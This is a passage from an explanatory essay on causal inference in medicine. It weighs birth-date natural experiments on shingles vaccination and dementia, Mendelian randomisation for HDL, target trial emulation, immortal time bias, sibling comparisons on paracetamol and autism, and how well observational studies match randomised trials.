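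The main analysis followed people for seven years and gave the most weight to those born closest to the cut-off. It found these reductions, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Diagnosis | Effect of being eligible | Effect of receiving the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.7) | 2.3 (0.5 to 3.9) |
| Dementia | 1.3 (0.2 to 2.7) | 3.5 (0.6 to 7.1) |

The second column is the instrumental-variable ratio, so it applies to people who took the vaccine because they were eligible. Dividing 1.3 by 0.472 gives 2.8 rather than the published 3.5, apparently because the published estimate uses a narrower range of birth dates. In relative terms, vaccination reduced dementia diagnoses by 20 per cent (6.5 to 33.4). The result for shingles was similar to that in randomised trials of the vaccine, which suggests that the method works, although those trials did not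 measure dementia.

Nobody could choose a birth date in 1933 to qualify for a vaccine in 2013, so the main threat is that something else changed at the same cut-off. Eyting and colleagues looked for it in several ways:

- Before the programme began, people on either side of the cut-off had similar rates of common diseases, flu vaccination and statin use.
- Census data showed no jump in education, which might have occurred because the cut-off is close to the start of the school year.
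- The same analysis at 2 September in other birth years found no effect on dementia.
- In the seven years before the programme, there was no jump in new dementia diagnoses at the 1933 cut-off.
- Afterwards, there was generally no jump in other common diseases or in the use of other preventive care.

They also combined the cut-off with difference-in-differences. This version allows for a jump at 2 September in every birth year and assumes only that, without the programme, the 1933 jump would have been the same size as in earlier years. They estimated that vaccination led to a reduction of 3.1 points (0.4 to 5.8). In a separate analysis of death certificates from England and Wales, being eligible for vaccination prevented about 1 in 20 deaths from dementia over nine years.

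These checks make confounding much less likely than in a study that compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people. They do less to rule out chance, because the interval for the main result almost reaches zero.

### Australia, Canada and the stages of dementia

Overlapping teams then looked for similar rules elsewhere. Australia began to offer the live shingles vaccine free to people in their seventies in November 2016, so people who had just turned 80 were not eligible. *Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Occurrence* (Pomirchy, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) found that eligibility there reduced the probability of a new dementia diagnosis over 7.4 years by 1.8 percentage points (0.4 to 3.3).

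In Ontario, people born before 1945 were never eligible for the shingles vaccination programme, those born in 1945 were eligible for only three and a half months, and those born from 1946 had at least a year longer (CIDRAP, *Analysis adds evidence that shingles vaccine prevents or delays new-onset dementia*). *Herpes zoster vaccination and incident dementia in Canada* (Pomirchy, Chung and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares people born on either side of two cut-offs, the start of 1945 and the start of 1946. Over five and a half years, dementia diagnoses were 2.0 percentage points lower among people born just after each cut-off than among those born just before it (confidence intervals 0.2 to 3.8 for 1945 and 0.4 to 3.5 for 1946). After the programme began, dementia was also less common among eligible people in Ontario than among people of the same age in provinces without a programme.

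The agreement is impressive, but the effect sizes are odd. In Australia, eligibility raised uptake by only 16.4 points, about a third of the jump in Wales, yet its estimated effect on dementia was larger, at 1.8 points. Dividing 1.8 by 16.4 implies that vaccination prevented dementia diagnoses in 11 per cent of the people who took it because they were eligible, about three times the Welsh figure. In Ontario, people at the cut-offs were about 71, when dementia is much rarer than at 80, so a fall of 2 points would be a larger proportional reduction than in Wales. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include smaller effects. Studies this imprecise reach statistical significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect.

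The same problem is more serious in the newest Welsh results. In *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease course* (*Cell*, December 2025), Xie, Eyting and colleagues found that vaccination reduced new diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment by 3.1 percentage points (1.0 to 6.2) over nine years. Among 14,350 people who already had dementia, it reduced deaths from dementia by 29.5 percentage points (0.6 to 62.9). Since 49 per cent of the whole group died of dementia, that would be a very large effect for a single injection, far larger than that of any existing treatment.

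Xie and colleagues say that the exact size of the effect is hard to determine. Their check on this group is also weak. In the nine years before the programme, when the cut-off should have made no difference, estimated dementia deaths were 5.2 points lower on the side that later became eligible, with an interval from 17.7 points lower to 6.7 points higher. That interval includes zero, but also a difference as large as the 8.5-point effect of eligibility found afterwards. Past heart disease differed significantly at the cut-off, but it was the only significant difference in 36 tests, and we would expect about two by chance. Adjusting for it did not remove the effect.

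### The English result

England used the same vaccine, starting date and cut-off as Wales. George Davey Smith and colleagues applied the same method to 6.3 million people in England, about twenty times the Welsh sample, and presented the results in June 2026. Prasad writes in *The Shingles vaccine DOES NOT reduce dementia in England* that recorded shingles fell by 0.12 percentage points over eight years, about one fewer case per 830 people, but dementia did not fall.

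The English study used hospital records, which Simpson (2026) objects miss many cases of dementia. *Review of study that refutes shingles vaccine effect on dementia* also notes that the study was still an unpublished preprint in September. Missing cases alone would be unlikely to hide the effect. In Wales, eligibility reduced dementia by 8.5 per cent, plus or minus about 6.6 percentage points. The English study had twenty times as many people, so its margin of error should be about 1.5 points, or about 2.1 if hospitals missed half the cases. If uptake was similar, a reduction of 8.5 per cent would still be obvious unless the vaccine mostly prevents cases that hospitals never record. That exception would fit badly with the *Cell* paper, which found large effects on people dying of dementia. Munro adds that the Welsh result hardly changes when researchers use only hospital data.

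Critics had other reasons for doubt:

- The benefit in Wales was mostly in women. Munro thinks this is unlikely for a disease that seems to develop in much the same way in both sexes. Eyting and colleagues reply that live vaccines often have stronger unintended benefits in women, and that their data can't rule out a substantial benefit in men.
- Dementia takes many years to develop, so Munro and Prasad find a benefit within a few years implausible. In Wales, the difference began to appear after more than a year, which is later than some critics suggest but still early for such a slow disease.
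- Regression discontinuity leaves analysts many choices, such as how wide a range of birth dates to include. But Prasad reports that when the English team varied these choices in the Welsh analysis, the size of the effect changed and its direction did not.

Nobody has explained why the two countries differ. The death-certificate result is also puzzling, because about 95 per cent of the people in that analysis lived in England, and it would be strange if eligibility prevented deaths from dementia there without reducing hospital diagnoses. Munro concludes that the vaccine probably doesn't prevent dementia, and notes that one research group produced all the positive results from birth-date cut-offs. The English study is much more precise than the others, so it should count for more. A reduction of a fifth now seems unlikely, though the study doesn't rule out a small effect.

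A randomised trial in Denmark is recruiting, and Munro says it will need more than 100,000 people to test for effects on dementia and cardiovascular disease over three years. Denmark doesn't routinely offer any shingles vaccine, so the trial can ethically have an unvaccinated group. However, the trial uses a newer vaccine, which contains a single viral protein instead of the live virus. A trial of the live vaccine would be harder to run in countries where everyone in the control group is entitled to the newer one.

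### Genes as instruments: the case of HDL

Davey Smith also helped to develop Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. A parent who carries two versions of a gene passes on one of them by chance, and the child's habits as an adult can't change which one. Inheriting a variant that raises the level of a substance in the blood is therefore somewhat like being randomly assigned to a higher level of it for life.

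HDL cholesterol is a well-known example. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, and there was a good biological explanation for this, since HDL particles carry cholesterol from the walls of arteries back to the liver. LDL, the so-called bad cholesterol, carries it the other way. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues compared the correlations with genetic estimates. The table shows how the odds of a heart attack change with one standard deviation more of each kind of cholesterol, where 1 means no change:

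| | Correlation in observational data | Genetic estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The genetic estimate supports LDL as a cause of heart attacks but does not clearly support HDL as one. The interval for HDL is wide, and many of the variants used in the estimate also affect other fats in the blood, so some may fail the exclusion assumption. Voight and colleagues therefore also studied a variant of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers had more HDL but similar levels of LDL and other fats. If the correlation between HDL and heart attacks were causal, carriers should have had about 13 per cent less risk of a heart attack. Their odds of having one were 0.99 times those of other people (interval 0.88 to 1.11).

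Drug trials also suggested that raising HDL does not in itself prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 72 per cent in a trial with about 15,000 patients, but 93 patients taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third and had no effect on heart attacks or other cardiovascular events. In a trial with more than 25,000 patients, adding niacin to standard treatment raised HDL but had no clear benefit. Anacetrapib doubled HDL and slightly reduced heart attacks, but it also lowered LDL enough to account for the benefit.

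A trial of a drug can establish what the drug does, but using the result to judge HDL requires the exclusion assumption. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so the extra deaths don't show that HDL is harmful. There is strong evidence that raising the amount of cholesterol in HDL particles does little to prevent heart attacks, because the genetic variant and the drugs have different side effects, yet neither the variant nor any of the drugs showed the benefit that the correlation predicted. HDL might still do something useful in the arteries that measuring its cholesterol doesn't capture.

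### Why data cannot fully test the exclusion assumption

Suppose we know only who was eligible for the shingles vaccine in Wales, who received it and who developed dementia. One explanation is that the vaccine prevents dementia and eligibility has no other effect on dementia. Another is that the vaccine has no effect on dementia, but the invitation to get it prompts some people to see a doctor, who treats their high blood pressure, and this prevents the same number of cases. Both explanations can produce the same data, however many people are included.

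Researchers can partly test the assumption that an instrument affects the outcome only through the proposed cause, because some patterns in the data are impossible if it holds. If two instruments for the same cause give very different answers, either one of them affects the outcome by another route or they affect different people. Researchers can also look for other routes directly, as Eyting and colleagues did when they checked whether eligible people used more preventive care. But this works only for routes that researchers have thought of and have data on.

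Small violations matter more when the instrument has a weak effect on uptake. If eligibility lowered the rate of dementia diagnosis by half a percentage point through some route other than vaccination, the ratio would add 1.1 points to the vaccine's apparent effect in Wales (0.5/0.472) and 3.0 points in Australia (0.5/0.164).

The exclusion assumption is therefore a claim about mechanism, specifically about how the instrument works. To defend it for the lottery, we need to know what young men did when they drew a low number. Some stayed in college to avoid the draft, and the extra education could have raised their earnings without any military service. For a gene, we need to know what it does in the body. For the shingles vaccine, we need to know what happens when a Welsh patient becomes eligible, but not how the vaccine might protect the brain.

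### What the shingles case implies when the mechanism is unknown

The Welsh study could support three different claims, and each depends on more knowledge of the steps involved:

1. Eligibility reduced dementia diagnoses. This requires only that nothing else changed at the cut-off.
2. The vaccine reduced dementia diagnoses. This also requires the exclusion assumption.
3. The vaccine reduced dementia. This also requires that vaccination didn't merely change who received a diagnosis.

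The third claim could be false even if the second is true. People with shingles see doctors, who may notice that a patient's memory is failing, so preventing shingles could prevent diagnoses without preventing any dementia. Eyting and colleagues estimate that, among people who took the vaccine because of the rule, it prevented shingles in 2.3 per cent and dementia diagnoses in 3.5 per cent. Even if every prevented case of shingles would have led to a dementia diagnosis, this would not account for the whole estimated reduction in diagnoses. They also found that shingles did not make a new dementia diagnosis more likely in the months that followed. Knowing the mechanism behind this alternative explanation helps to exclude it, even though the mechanism by which the vaccine would prevent dementia remains unknown.

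The researchers consider two mechanisms plausible, though neither is well established. The shingles vaccine may stop the virus from reactivating in the nerves, which often happens without a visible rash, or it may strengthen the immune system more generally. Reactivation can cause inflammation and damage blood vessels in the brain, which supports the first mechanism. The larger effect in women gives some support to the second, because the vaccine prevented shingles about equally well in both sexes.

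The English and Welsh results conflict, and an established mechanism would help to interpret them. It might show, for example, whether the vaccine should prevent the kinds of dementia that hospitals record. If the English study had found the same reduction as the Welsh one, we could reasonably have accepted that the live vaccine prevents dementia, even without knowing how. Two precise natural experiments would have been better evidence than either mechanism, though they would still have depended on the exclusion assumption.

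It would also help researchers extrapolate to the newer vaccine, which prevents shingles better than the live one. If the benefit comes from keeping the virus inactive, the newer vaccine should prevent at least as much dementia. *The recombinant shingles vaccine is associated with lower risk of dementia* offers some support for this. It compared Americans vaccinated against shingles just before and just after October 2017, when the newer vaccine began to replace the live one. But a review, *Efficacy and Effectiveness of the Recombinant Zoster Vaccine Against Herpes Zoster*, rates the evidence that the newer vaccine prevents dementia as low-certainty, partly because other vaccines appear to have similar benefits. If the benefit instead depends on a general response to a live virus, the newer vaccine may not provide it. A negative result in Denmark would then leave open whether the Welsh result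 was real.

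## Observational studies designed like trials, and how well they match real ones

For most treatments, no birth-date rule or lottery decides who gets them, but researchers can still plan an observational study as if it were a trial. In target trial emulation, they write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. Hubbard (2024), in *Target Trial Emulation Potential and Pitfalls*, notes that methodologists have long recommended borrowing design principles from trials. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins published the best-known account of the current framework in 2016.

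### Writing the protocol

Suppose researchers want to know whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent dementia in people over 70. Their protocol might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | Imagined trial | Emulation from medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Over 70, no dementia, no statin in the past year | The same, judged only from records made before follow-up starts |
| Strategies compared | Start a statin now, or don't | The same, with a first prescription counting as a start |
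| Assignment | By chance | By doctors and patients, with adjustment for their recorded reasons |
| Start of follow-up | The day of randomisation | The day an eligible person does or doesn't start |
| Outcome | Dementia within ten years | A dementia diagnosis in the records within ten years |
| Estimand | Effect of being assigned to start | Effect of starting |

The estimand is the quantity the study is designed to estimate. Here it is an intention-to-treat effect, so the analysis keeps people in their original group even if they later stop taking the drug. Researchers who want to estimate the effect of taking statins for the full ten years also have to adjust for the reasons people stop.

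Records can't reproduce random assignment, so analysts match similar people or weight them. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors treated 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. Weighting each treated patient by 1 divided by their probability of treatment makes the 400 treated severe cases count as 500 (400/0.8) and the 100 treated mild cases also count as 500 (100/0.2). The recovery rate among the treated becomes 70 per cent, as it did with the adjustment formula. Like the formula, this works only if severity is the sole confounder. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* accordingly claims that emulation solves problems of incorrect design but not problems of limited data.

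Many emulations have been hard to check. A 2023 systematic review of 200 emulations found that 57 per cent did not describe the protocol of the imagined trial and its emulation. In response, *Transparent reporting of observational studies emulating a target trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) set out a 21-item checklist for specifying the imagined trial and showing how each part of it was mapped to the data.

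### How a misplaced start creates a false benefit

In a trial, a person becomes eligible, is assigned a treatment and enters follow-up at almost the same moment. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) calls this moment time zero. It cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than three-quarters had at least one avoidable bias because these three events did not coincide.

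Suppose 1,000 people learn that they have cancer. A fifth die in the first six months, and a fifth of the survivors die in the next six. At six months, half of the survivors, chosen more or less at random, start a drug that does nothing.

| | Started the drug | Never started it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 600 |
| Deaths in the first six months | 0 | 200 |
| Deaths in the next six months | 80 | 80 |
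| Died within a year of diagnosis | 20% | 47% |

An analyst who follows both groups from diagnosis would conclude that a useless drug cuts deaths by more than half, because patients had to survive six months to join the treated group. Epidemiologists call those months immortal time. If the analyst starts follow-up at six months instead, 80 of 400 patients die in each group and the apparent benefit disappears.

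That correction applies only to people who have already survived six months. A newly diagnosed patient might want to compare starting the drug at six months with never starting it. At diagnosis, every patient's record fits both plans, so the analyst can put a copy of it in each group. The 200 early deaths count under both plans. At six months, each survivor's record stops fitting one of the plans, and the analyst drops that copy. This leaves 400 survivors in each group, and each gets a weight of two to make up for the 400 dropped copies. The 80 deaths among them count as 160, which brings the total to 360 deaths per 1,000 under either plan. With real patients, the weights also have to reflect why some people started the drug and others didn't.

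The error can be this large in practice. Hansford and colleagues describe a study by Kuehne and colleagues, who analysed one chemotherapy treatment for ovarian cancer in several ways. With immortal time included, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people in two groups die, was 0.56. When the researchers emulated an actual trial, it was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), compatible with the trial's result. A similar error once made statins seem to prevent cancer. Some studies had classified people by how long they took statins, but only people who stayed free of cancer could become long-term users. A trial emulation with 733,804 people found no protection against cancer.

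### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1990s, millions of women took hormones after menopause, partly because cohort studies suggested they protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 summary of those studies, in which women who took oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of non-users. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial with more than 16,000 women, reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for the same combination.

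Confounding was the obvious explanation, because women who took hormones tended to be wealthier and healthier. But many of the cohort studies had also compared non-users with current users, most of whom had started years earlier. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose 10 per cent of women have diseased arteries, 20 per cent of these women have a first heart attack each year, and no other women have one. Suppose also that hormones raise the risk for women with diseased arteries from 20 to 60 per cent in the first year of use and have no effect afterwards.

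| Heart attacks | 1,000 women who start hormones | 1,000 women who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Both years | 68 | 36 |

A study that enrols only women who are still free of heart disease at the start of the second year would find half as many heart attacks among users as among non-users. This is because it leaves out the most vulnerable users, whom the hormones harmed in the first year.

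In 2008, Hernán, Alonso, Logan and colleagues reanalysed one of the main cohorts, the Nurses' Health Study, as a series of trials. For each two-year period, they compared eligible women who had just started combined therapy with women who hadn't.

| Comparison | Risk or hazard ratio for heart disease (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Earlier cohort studies, users against non-users | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.84) |
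| Women's Health Initiative trial | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| Nurses, starters against non-starters, first two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) |
| Nurses, starters against non-starters, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) |

The reanalysis found an increase in risk similar to the trial's only in the first two years, although Hansford and colleagues report the finding without that limit. Over the whole follow-up, it showed neither the earlier apparent protection nor harm. Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to the length of follow-up and the time since menopause. The ratio was 0.84 among nurses within ten years of menopause and 1.12 among the others, although both intervals included 1. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* points out that most women in the trial had started hormones long after menopause.

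Redesigning the analysis removed a large error from one dataset, and a difference in the women studied may explain much of the remaining discrepancy. But *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covered research published from 2000 to 2019, and its observational studies still showed about 21 per cent fewer heart attacks among users. The women in its trials were older and had more illnesses, but the review could not show that this accounted for the whole difference between the trials and the observational studies.

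### Negative controls

Choosing the right time zero doesn't remove confounding by variables that nobody recorded. One way to look for such confounding is to repeat the analysis with an outcome that the treatment can't affect. Finke (2026), in *In Praise of Observational Evidence*, gives the example of a cancer drug, which should not change a patient's chance of being hit by a truck. If the analysis finds that it does, something other than the drug differs between the groups.

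In a 2006 study of about 72,500 older Americans, Lisa Jackson and colleagues compared deaths before and during the flu season. During the season, vaccinated people were 44 per cent less likely to die than unvaccinated people. But before it began, when the vaccine could have prevented hardly any deaths, vaccinated people were 61 per cent less likely to die. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, and this could account for the whole apparent benefit.

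A failed negative control is more informative than a passed one, because a control can miss a problem if it does not share the confounder. Frailty affects both flu vaccination and death, but it may have little to do with being hit by a truck, so finding no association between vaccination and truck accidents would be only weak evidence against confounding by frailty.

### Paracetamol, autism and siblings

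Siblings share a mother, many of their genes and much of their upbringing. If a mother took a drug during one pregnancy but not another, comparing the two children removes confounding by anything that stayed the same between the pregnancies.

Researchers have used this design to study paracetamol, known in the United States as acetaminophen or Tylenol. In September 2025, the US government said it would change the drug's label to warn of a possible link between use in pregnancy and autism. Several cohort studies had found this correlation. But women take paracetamol for fever, pain and infection, which may affect a pregnancy or be more common in families with a genetic disposition to autism.

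Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 2.5 million Swedish children. After adjustment for recorded confounders, children whose mothers had used paracetamol were slightly more likely to receive an autism diagnosis, with a hazard ratio of 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08). In comparisons between siblings, the ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04). In January 2026, Francesco D'Antonio and colleagues pooled the available sibling comparisons and got an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03). The pooled result is so close to the Swedish one that the Swedish data must supply most of the weight, so it shouldn't count as an independent finding.

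Sibling comparisons magnify the effect of errors in recording who took the drug. Swedish records listed paracetamol use in only 7.5 per cent of pregnancies, while surveys in other countries suggest that about half of pregnant women take it. If the drug raised the risk of autism by 20 per cent and half of the recorded non-users had taken it, the non-users' average risk would be 1.1 times the true baseline, and the apparent increase would shrink to 9 per cent (1.2/1.1). Within families it would shrink further, because a woman who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy probably takes it in the next. If 80 per cent of the supposedly unexposed siblings had been exposed, only a 3 per cent increase would remain (1.2/1.16), which the Swedish interval doesn't exclude.

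Even with errors that bad, the top of the interval corresponds to a true increase of only about 24 per cent. The sibling data are therefore strong evidence against a large effect of ordinary use, but weaker evidence against a small one. They provide little evidence about the effects of very heavy use, since few mothers in the records took the drug for long.

### Triangulation

Researchers can combine methods with different weaknesses, which epidemiologists call triangulation. For paracetamol, ordinary cohort comparisons probably exaggerate the risk, because some illnesses and genes are more common among people who take painkillers. Sibling comparisons tend to understate any effect because of recording errors. If both had shown a raised risk, neither bias alone could have explained the agreement.

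A third comparison uses fathers. In a Norwegian study by Eivind Ystrom and colleagues (2017), children whose mothers had used paracetamol for at least 29 days of pregnancy were 2.2 times as likely to be diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Children whose fathers had used it for that long in the six months before pregnancy were 2.1 times as likely to be diagnosed, although a father's tablets don't reach the fetus. The researchers mentioned a possible effect on sperm, but a shared characteristic of families who take many painkillers is a simpler explanation. Because the study measured ADHD rather than autism, it bears only indirectly on the Swedish result.

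Some correlations persist when siblings are compared. Swedish mothers who smoked in one pregnancy and not in another had lighter babies when they smoked, and in trials, programmes that help pregnant women to quit have also raised birth weight. By contrast, the link between smoking in pregnancy and children's later criminality mostly disappeared among siblings.

Triangulation is one reason to doubt that every observational study should look like a trial. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, argues against making resemblance to a trial the general standard. Doll and Hill's hospital study of smoking looked nothing like a trial, but it strengthened the causal case because its likely errors differed from those of the cohort study of doctors. Triangulation and trial emulation are compatible in practice, since an emulation can include negative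 controls and its results can be considered alongside those of a sibling study.

### Tests against experiments in economics and advertising

All these checks are indirect. When a randomised trial exists, researchers can test observational methods directly by seeing whether they reproduce its result. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a programme that used a lottery to choose which disadvantaged American applicants received temporary jobs. The lottery showed that the programme had raised men's earnings in 1978 by about $900. LaLonde then replaced the men who had lost the lottery with men from national surveys. In one raw comparison, the programme appeared to have reduced earnings by more than $15,000, because the men in the survey had been much better off from the start. The statistical corrections of the day gave widely varying estimates, and without the lottery result nobody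 could have known which to believe.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial's answer by matching participants with survey respondents who had similar characteristics, including earlier earnings. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later showed that this success depended heavily on which participants the analysis included. Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu (2025) reanalysed the data with modern methods, which largely agreed with one another when the analysis kept only men who had close counterparts in the surveys. But the same methods also found "effects" on earnings in a year before the programme began. Because they failed this negative control, their agreement with one another, or even with the trial, was not a good reason to trust them here.

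Facebook's experiments are a harder test because the company records so much about its users. It can measure an advertisement's true effect by withholding it from randomly chosen people. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer (2023) compared 663 such experiments with observational estimates that adjusted for more than 5,000 user characteristics. In the experiments, the median advertising campaign raised purchases and other actions close to a purchase by 5 per cent. The better of the two observational methods gave a median of 24 per cent. For earlier actions, such as viewing a page, the figures were 29 and 83 per cent.

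Facebook's software chooses who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, so the people who see one would have bought more than others even without it. Thousands of recorded characteristics did not capture everything that determined who saw the advertisements. This problem may be smaller in medicine, because doctors do not usually choose whom to treat by predicting the outcome that researchers will later measure, though they sometimes avoid giving a drug to someone who looks likely to die.

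### Tests against trials in medicine

Stanley Young and Alan Karr (2011) collected 12 randomised trials that had tested 52 claims from observational studies, many of them about vitamins. None of the 52 claims reached statistical significance in the claimed direction, and five were significant in the opposite one. Some claims were tested in the same trial, so the results are weaker evidence than 52 independent failures would be. But if most of the claims had been true and the trials reasonably large, dozens should have been confirmed.

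RCT-DUPLICATE, a project led by Shirley Wang and Sebastian Schneeweiss, had much better results in 2023. The team used three American insurance databases to emulate 32 drug trials. The correlation between their estimates and the trials' results was 0.82, and in 75 per cent of the pairs the difference could easily be due to chance. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the databases allowed the team to copy closely, and 0.53 for the other 16.

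*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, extended the comparison to 49 studies from many countries. In July 2026 the *BMJ* published a correction that fixed several data errors and removed one of the original 107 comparisons, involving a leukaemia trial called RESONATE-2, because the supposed emulation had partly used data from randomised trials. The figures changed only slightly. Across the remaining 106 pairs, the correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58, and in 79 per cent of pairs the results differed by no more than chance could explain. For the 62 closer emulations, the correlation was 0.83 and the share was 87 per cent.

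Overall, the emulations were not biased in one direction. The average ratio of an emulation's estimate to its trial's was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03). Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, though, so a single emulation could still be far from its trial. Emulations tended to understate the effects of treatment on blood clots and overstate them for respiratory outcomes. In 41 per cent of pairs, the emulation differed from the trial by 20 per cent or more. A difference of 20 per cent can turn a true hazard ratio of 0.85 into 1.02.

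### How often would two trials agree?

No one should expect perfect agreement, because two trials of the same drug in the same population would not agree perfectly either. Wang and colleagues used several measures, and for three of them it is possible to work out roughly how two ideal trials would do:

| Measure of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 closer emulations | Two ideal trials |
|---|---|---|---|
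| Difference no larger than chance readily explains | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| Emulation's estimate lies in the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% | 83% |
| Same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% | 68% |

The 83 per cent figure applies when the two trials are the same size. The interval allows for chance in only one of them, although both estimates vary. The 68 per cent figure applies when each trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so that both succeed 64 per cent of the time and both fail 4 per cent of the time. Against these benchmarks, the closer emulations look fairly good. By the first measure, 8 of the 62 disagreed, compared with about 3 expected from chance alone. Among all 106 pairs, 22 disagreed, compared with about 5 expected from chance.

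The first measure also makes it easier for small studies to count as agreeing. Suppose a trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.07, and an equally precise emulation finds 1.15. The trial suggests that the drug helps and the emulation suggests that it harms, yet the pair counts as agreeing because both estimates are so uncertain.

The correlation between observational and trial results depends on which trials are compared. If the drugs differ greatly in how well they work, even rough estimates will put them in approximately the right order. If their true effects vary by only as much as the random error in each study, the results of two sets of ideal trials would correlate at 0.5. Doubling the spread of true effects would raise this to 0.8 without making any study more accurate.

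The choice of trials also helps to explain why agreement rates range from none of 52 to 87 per cent. The trials Young and Karr reviewed tested hopeful claims about treatments such as vitamins, which health-conscious people choose to take and which mostly turned out to have no effect. The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials that it could plausibly imitate using insurance records, and these often compared one prescription drug with another. An agreement rate depends on the questions studied as much as on the method, and nobody has drawn a random sample of the questions that doctors ask.

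### Is this record good enough?

The oncologist Prasad thinks observational studies don't match trials often enough to be trusted. He estimates that they usually agree 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compares this with 50 per cent for a coin toss, and wants nearly 100 per cent before trusting a design. No design, including the randomised trial, could meet that standard on the measures above. The coin is also a poor comparison, since a coin toss would not put an estimate inside a trial's confidence interval half the time. But his more important complaint is that readers can't tell which studies are wrong, and the evidence supports him. When Wang and colleagues combined the features that best predicted disagreement, such as a drug whose effect is delayed, their model explained only about 10 per cent of the variation.

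Prasad, in *Time to rename target trials, 'observational studies'*, adds that the emulators already knew the trials' results, which made them easier to match. All the emulations in the *BMJ* review came after the trials they copied, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. An earlier review by Lars Hemkens and colleagues covered 16 questions on which an observational study came before the trials, and found that those studies tended to exaggerate the benefits markedly. Most were not target trial emulations, so errors like immortal time may explain some of the exaggeration, but the contrast is a reason to give less weight to the emulations' later success in matching trials.

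Some of his examples are weaker than he suggests. He says that a trial of 9,000 people "completely contradicts" an emulation on statins and dementia from days earlier. His description of the emulation fits a Danish study that the European Society of Cardiology announced on 30 August (ESC, 2026). In people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, starting a statin early was associated with a 15 per cent lower risk of dementia over ten years. The trial appears to be STAREE, which randomised 9,971 Australians aged 70 or over and excluded anyone with diabetes, according to EMJ's *Statin Therapy in Healthy Older Adults* (2026). ACC's *STAREE* (2026) reports that statins reduced major cardiovascular events by 30 per cent over about six years, but Ynetnews' *Should adults over 70 take statins?* reports no significant reduction in dementia.

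The two studies therefore could not have shared any patients, and a non-significant result does not by itself exclude a 15 per cent reduction. The trial still makes it less likely that the Danish result is causal, since it would be a little surprising if statins protected only diabetics. PsyPost's *Common cholesterol medications do not alter long term dementia risk* describes another emulation, which had found no long-term effect. So studies labelled "target trials" had reached both answers, and choosing between them required other evidence. The GLP-1 drugs on Prasad's list are also hard to compare, because the observational studies mostly concerned prevention and the trials tested treatment. His example of the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) is closer to a fair test, because both studies looked at severely ill hospital patients. An emulation found that the drug greatly reduced deaths, but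 a randomised trial found no benefit.

Finke, who works in public health, argues that confounding is less of a threat than people believe because researchers now have better methods, more data and faster computers. He wants to know whether having a skilled health worker at a birth makes Ethiopian mothers more likely to vaccinate their babies. A trial would have to withhold a health worker from half of the women in labour, but survey data already record who had help and who later vaccinated, along with the mothers' education and wealth. He also points to a trial emulation that compared the Moderna and Pfizer Covid vaccines in about 900,000 recipients of each, which neither manufacturer had much reason to pay for.

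These are good examples of questions that observational data can help with. The vaccine comparison is especially suitable because which of two similar vaccines a person received often depended on what the clinic had in stock. Finke goes further and says that a large enough observational study can beat a smaller trial if the researchers can argue that they observed all the confounders. That condition is crucial, because a larger sample does not remove hidden confounding. Suppose 10 per cent of untreated patients die and hidden confounding shifts the estimated effect by one percentage point. A trial with 1,800 patients in each group has a typical random error of about one point, so it is about as accurate as the observational study would be even if it included every patient in the world.

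Prasad and Finke disagree less than their tone implies. Prasad accepts that a drug which cured late-stage Alzheimer's would need no randomised trial, and Finke admits that nobody can fully test for unobserved confounders. They differ mostly over how to treat modest effects, such as a 10 or 20 per cent reduction in risk. For effects of that size, the *BMJ* figures support Prasad, because the usual gap between an emulation and its trial is about as large as the effect itself. They don't support him when the effect is several times larger, or when the alternative to an imperfect study is a guess, as it may be in Ethiopia.

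Predicting trial results in advance would be a better test than any of these comparisons, and Prasad himself asks for predictions of trials that are still running. At least one such prediction has been made. Elisabetta Patorno and colleagues used insurance claims to predict the result of CAROLINA, a trial comparing the cardiovascular safety of two diabetes drugs, while it was under way. They estimated a hazard ratio of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05), and the trial found 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14). But comparing two similar drugs is relatively easy, and one success proves little. A few dozen registered predictions, for trials chosen by someone else, would prevent emulators from using hindsight or picking favourable questions.

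## When correlation alone is enough for prediction and decisions

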